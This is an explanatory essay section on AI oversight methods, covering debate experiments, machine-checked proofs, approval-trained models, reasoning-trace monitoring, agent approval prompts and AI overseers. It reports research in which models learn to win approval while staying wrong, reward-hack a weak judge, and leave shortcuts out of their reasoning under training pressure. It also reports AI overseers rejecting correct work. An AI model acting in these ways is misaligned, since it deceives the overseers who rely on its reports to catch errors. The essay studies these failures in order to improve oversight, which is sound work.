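The early results depended on what the judge could see. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters had read a story and the judges had not, though the debaters could show them quotations from it. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting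 the judge answer alone.

An opponent is most useful when it can show the judge decisive evidence the judge would not have found. If one debater claims that a character left town in anger, the other can quote the line in which she leaves to visit her sister, and the judge only has to read that line. When the judge already has the full story, the opponent saves them some reading by finding the line. If the dispute is about a long chain of reasoning the judge can't follow, two opposing chains may be no easier to judge than one. Jain and colleagues' opposing write-ups did not help people check facts, though people may have ignored them because they were long.

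The largest recent experiment with human judges is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions to judge claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each copy argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

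Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another condition, a single AI argued for one of the two statements, and people could question it. Accuracy in that condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the drop could be due to chance.

This evidence that debate works better than a single advocate is weaker than it first appears. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so its score would also have risen if people had only become unsure and guessed again. Judging from the percentages, only about 92 people read a debate in the basic condition and 80 heard a single advocate. In groups that small, the gap between the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for a single advocate, could easily arise by chance. Combining the basic condition with people who read a debate before discussing it in a group gives 61.3%, which is more clearly better than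 guessing.

The human judges' confidence also helped to identify good judgments. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate made up 27.6% of this pool, and 75% of them were right. A system could act on confident judgments and send the rest for further review, though a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong. When the judges' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and discussion among the judges did not improve it further.

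People who already know that an AI is usually right may be harder to help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges who could see such an AI's output, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is not straightforward. Carro and colleagues' participants saw one AI argue each side, so they had no such verdict to rely on. Stronger systems may also reduce the benefit of every oversight method. Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, tested AI overseers in four games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

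### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics and some software, the right format lets a program check the AI's work. An AI can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The program applies the same rules to a proof of a million lines as to a proof of ten. The overseer doesn't have to follow the argument, and persuasive writing has no effect on the result. The third premise is then true even of proofs that no person could have found or could read in a lifetime.

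The overseer still has to confirm that the AI proved the right statement. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If someone leaves out the word "prime" when translating it into Lean, the statement becomes trivial (10 is 9 + 1, for example), and the computer will correctly accept a short proof. A mistake in a definition that the statement uses can have the same effect. The overseer should also check that the proof assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms. These checks usually take far less reading than the proof, but they require someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

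Outside mathematics, much of the difficulty is in writing the statement to be proved. A lender could get a proof that its software never recommends a loan when the estimated chance of repayment is below 80%, but not that the estimate is right or that 80% is a fair threshold. Overseers still need evidence and argument to judge questions like those.

### Outputs trained to win approval

The fourth premise is the least secure, because developers often train AI on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more common. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which raters would reject 700 and approve 300. Training discourages the 700 and encourages the 300. The model may make fewer errors afterwards, but more of the remaining ones will be the kind people miss. The catch rate can therefore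 fall even if the overseers and their display stay the same.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After the training, people approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. A display that passed a trial before such training would need to be tested again afterwards.

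Developers can also train models to give answers that are easy to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model, the checker, could verify. They alternated this with training the same model to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker, and training the checker to detect them. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The model trained this way also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

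In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge approved its solutions. When the judge saw only the solutions, it approved more and more of them while the share that were correct fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge ruled on it, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed at its peak for longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

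The critic also had an incentive to mislead the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also stops the critic from fully explaining complicated errors, but they think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose some such restriction. In this setting, the choice of format determined whether oversight worked, but the judge was an AI and the tasks had known answers.

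Training can also affect the written reasoning that overseers read for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, that directly discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report as finding that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.

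The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. An overseer who missed nothing in the reasoning could therefore have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts from it at first, and 64% at the end. Someone who only counted mentions would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grading ignored the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline.

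An overseer who reads the reasoning can create the same pressure indirectly. If a developer finds a shortcut there and retrains the model to remove it, the model may instead learn to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning. A lender that wants a reasoning trace to remain useful for catching errors should not use it in rewarding or penalising the model. The lender should also sometimes check the work by another method, to measure how many errors the trace omits.

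### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents give overseers a different task, because an agent acts while the person watches. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests.

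That figure doesn't prove oversight is failing, since most of the commands may be safe. The share of dangerous commands that people block is a better measure. The blog Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

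Anthropic published its comparison to support making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the result. A full comparison would also include the share of harmless commands that people and the classifier each blocked. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a person clicking through requests one at a time looks like a poor safeguard, no matter how many false alarms the classifier raises.

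Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts, so a person can compare it with what they wanted. A single command often makes little sense without the steps around it, and it interrupts people who are waiting for the work to finish.

The difference may not come entirely from format. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and people may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds. A rejection rate also doesn't measure whether people catch dangerous plans. Still, a designer could reasonably ask people to approve the plan and the few actions that are hard to undo, and leave routine commands to a classifier. People would then make fewer decisions, with more context for each.

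### When the overseer is an AI

Using AI for routine checks raises the question of which format suits an AI overseer. Chen and colleagues gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the failure. The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have checked. In the most elaborate version, the assistant said it had verified the criterion at issue, a false claim whenever the recommendation was wrong.

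The models caught 99% to 100% of the errors regardless of what the assistant claimed, and they nearly always named the criterion the assistant had broken. But the elaborate accounts made some models reject correct recommendations.

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, most elaborate account | The same, with each review labelled by restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
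| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models rejected correct work less often to begin with, and the accounts affected them much less. Their rejection rates for correct work rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Part of the problem was how the evidence was displayed. In the main version, the reviews had no label naming the restaurant, and this was the stated reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated that reason. But even with labels, the three models in the table rejected more correct work as the assistant's account got longer. They seemed to require proof of each extra claim, and some rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed it.

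People, by contrast, usually accept more when given written reasons. A display that works for human overseers may therefore fail with an AI overseer, and tests on one can't replace tests on the other. The experiment also doesn't show that AI overseers are immune to persuasion, since the evidence of every error was in plain view. An elaborate explanation might still hide an error that takes more work to find.

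Rejecting correct work reduces the time an AI overseer saves people, because the rejected cases usually go back to a person. For tasks evenly split between right and wrong recommendations, Chen and colleagues calculate that showing a detailed account instead of none is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Confidence scores did not help identify the mistakes of Qwen, the model most prone to reject recommendations. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

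Debate also had mixed effects on AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as random guessing.

Using several AI judges did not reliably help. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to hold a false belief about the topic. When the panels had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority often gave way whether or not they were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from different models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven identical copies. An organisation that adds a second AI overseer to check the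 first should therefore choose a different model and test the pair on work known to be correct as well as on planted errors.
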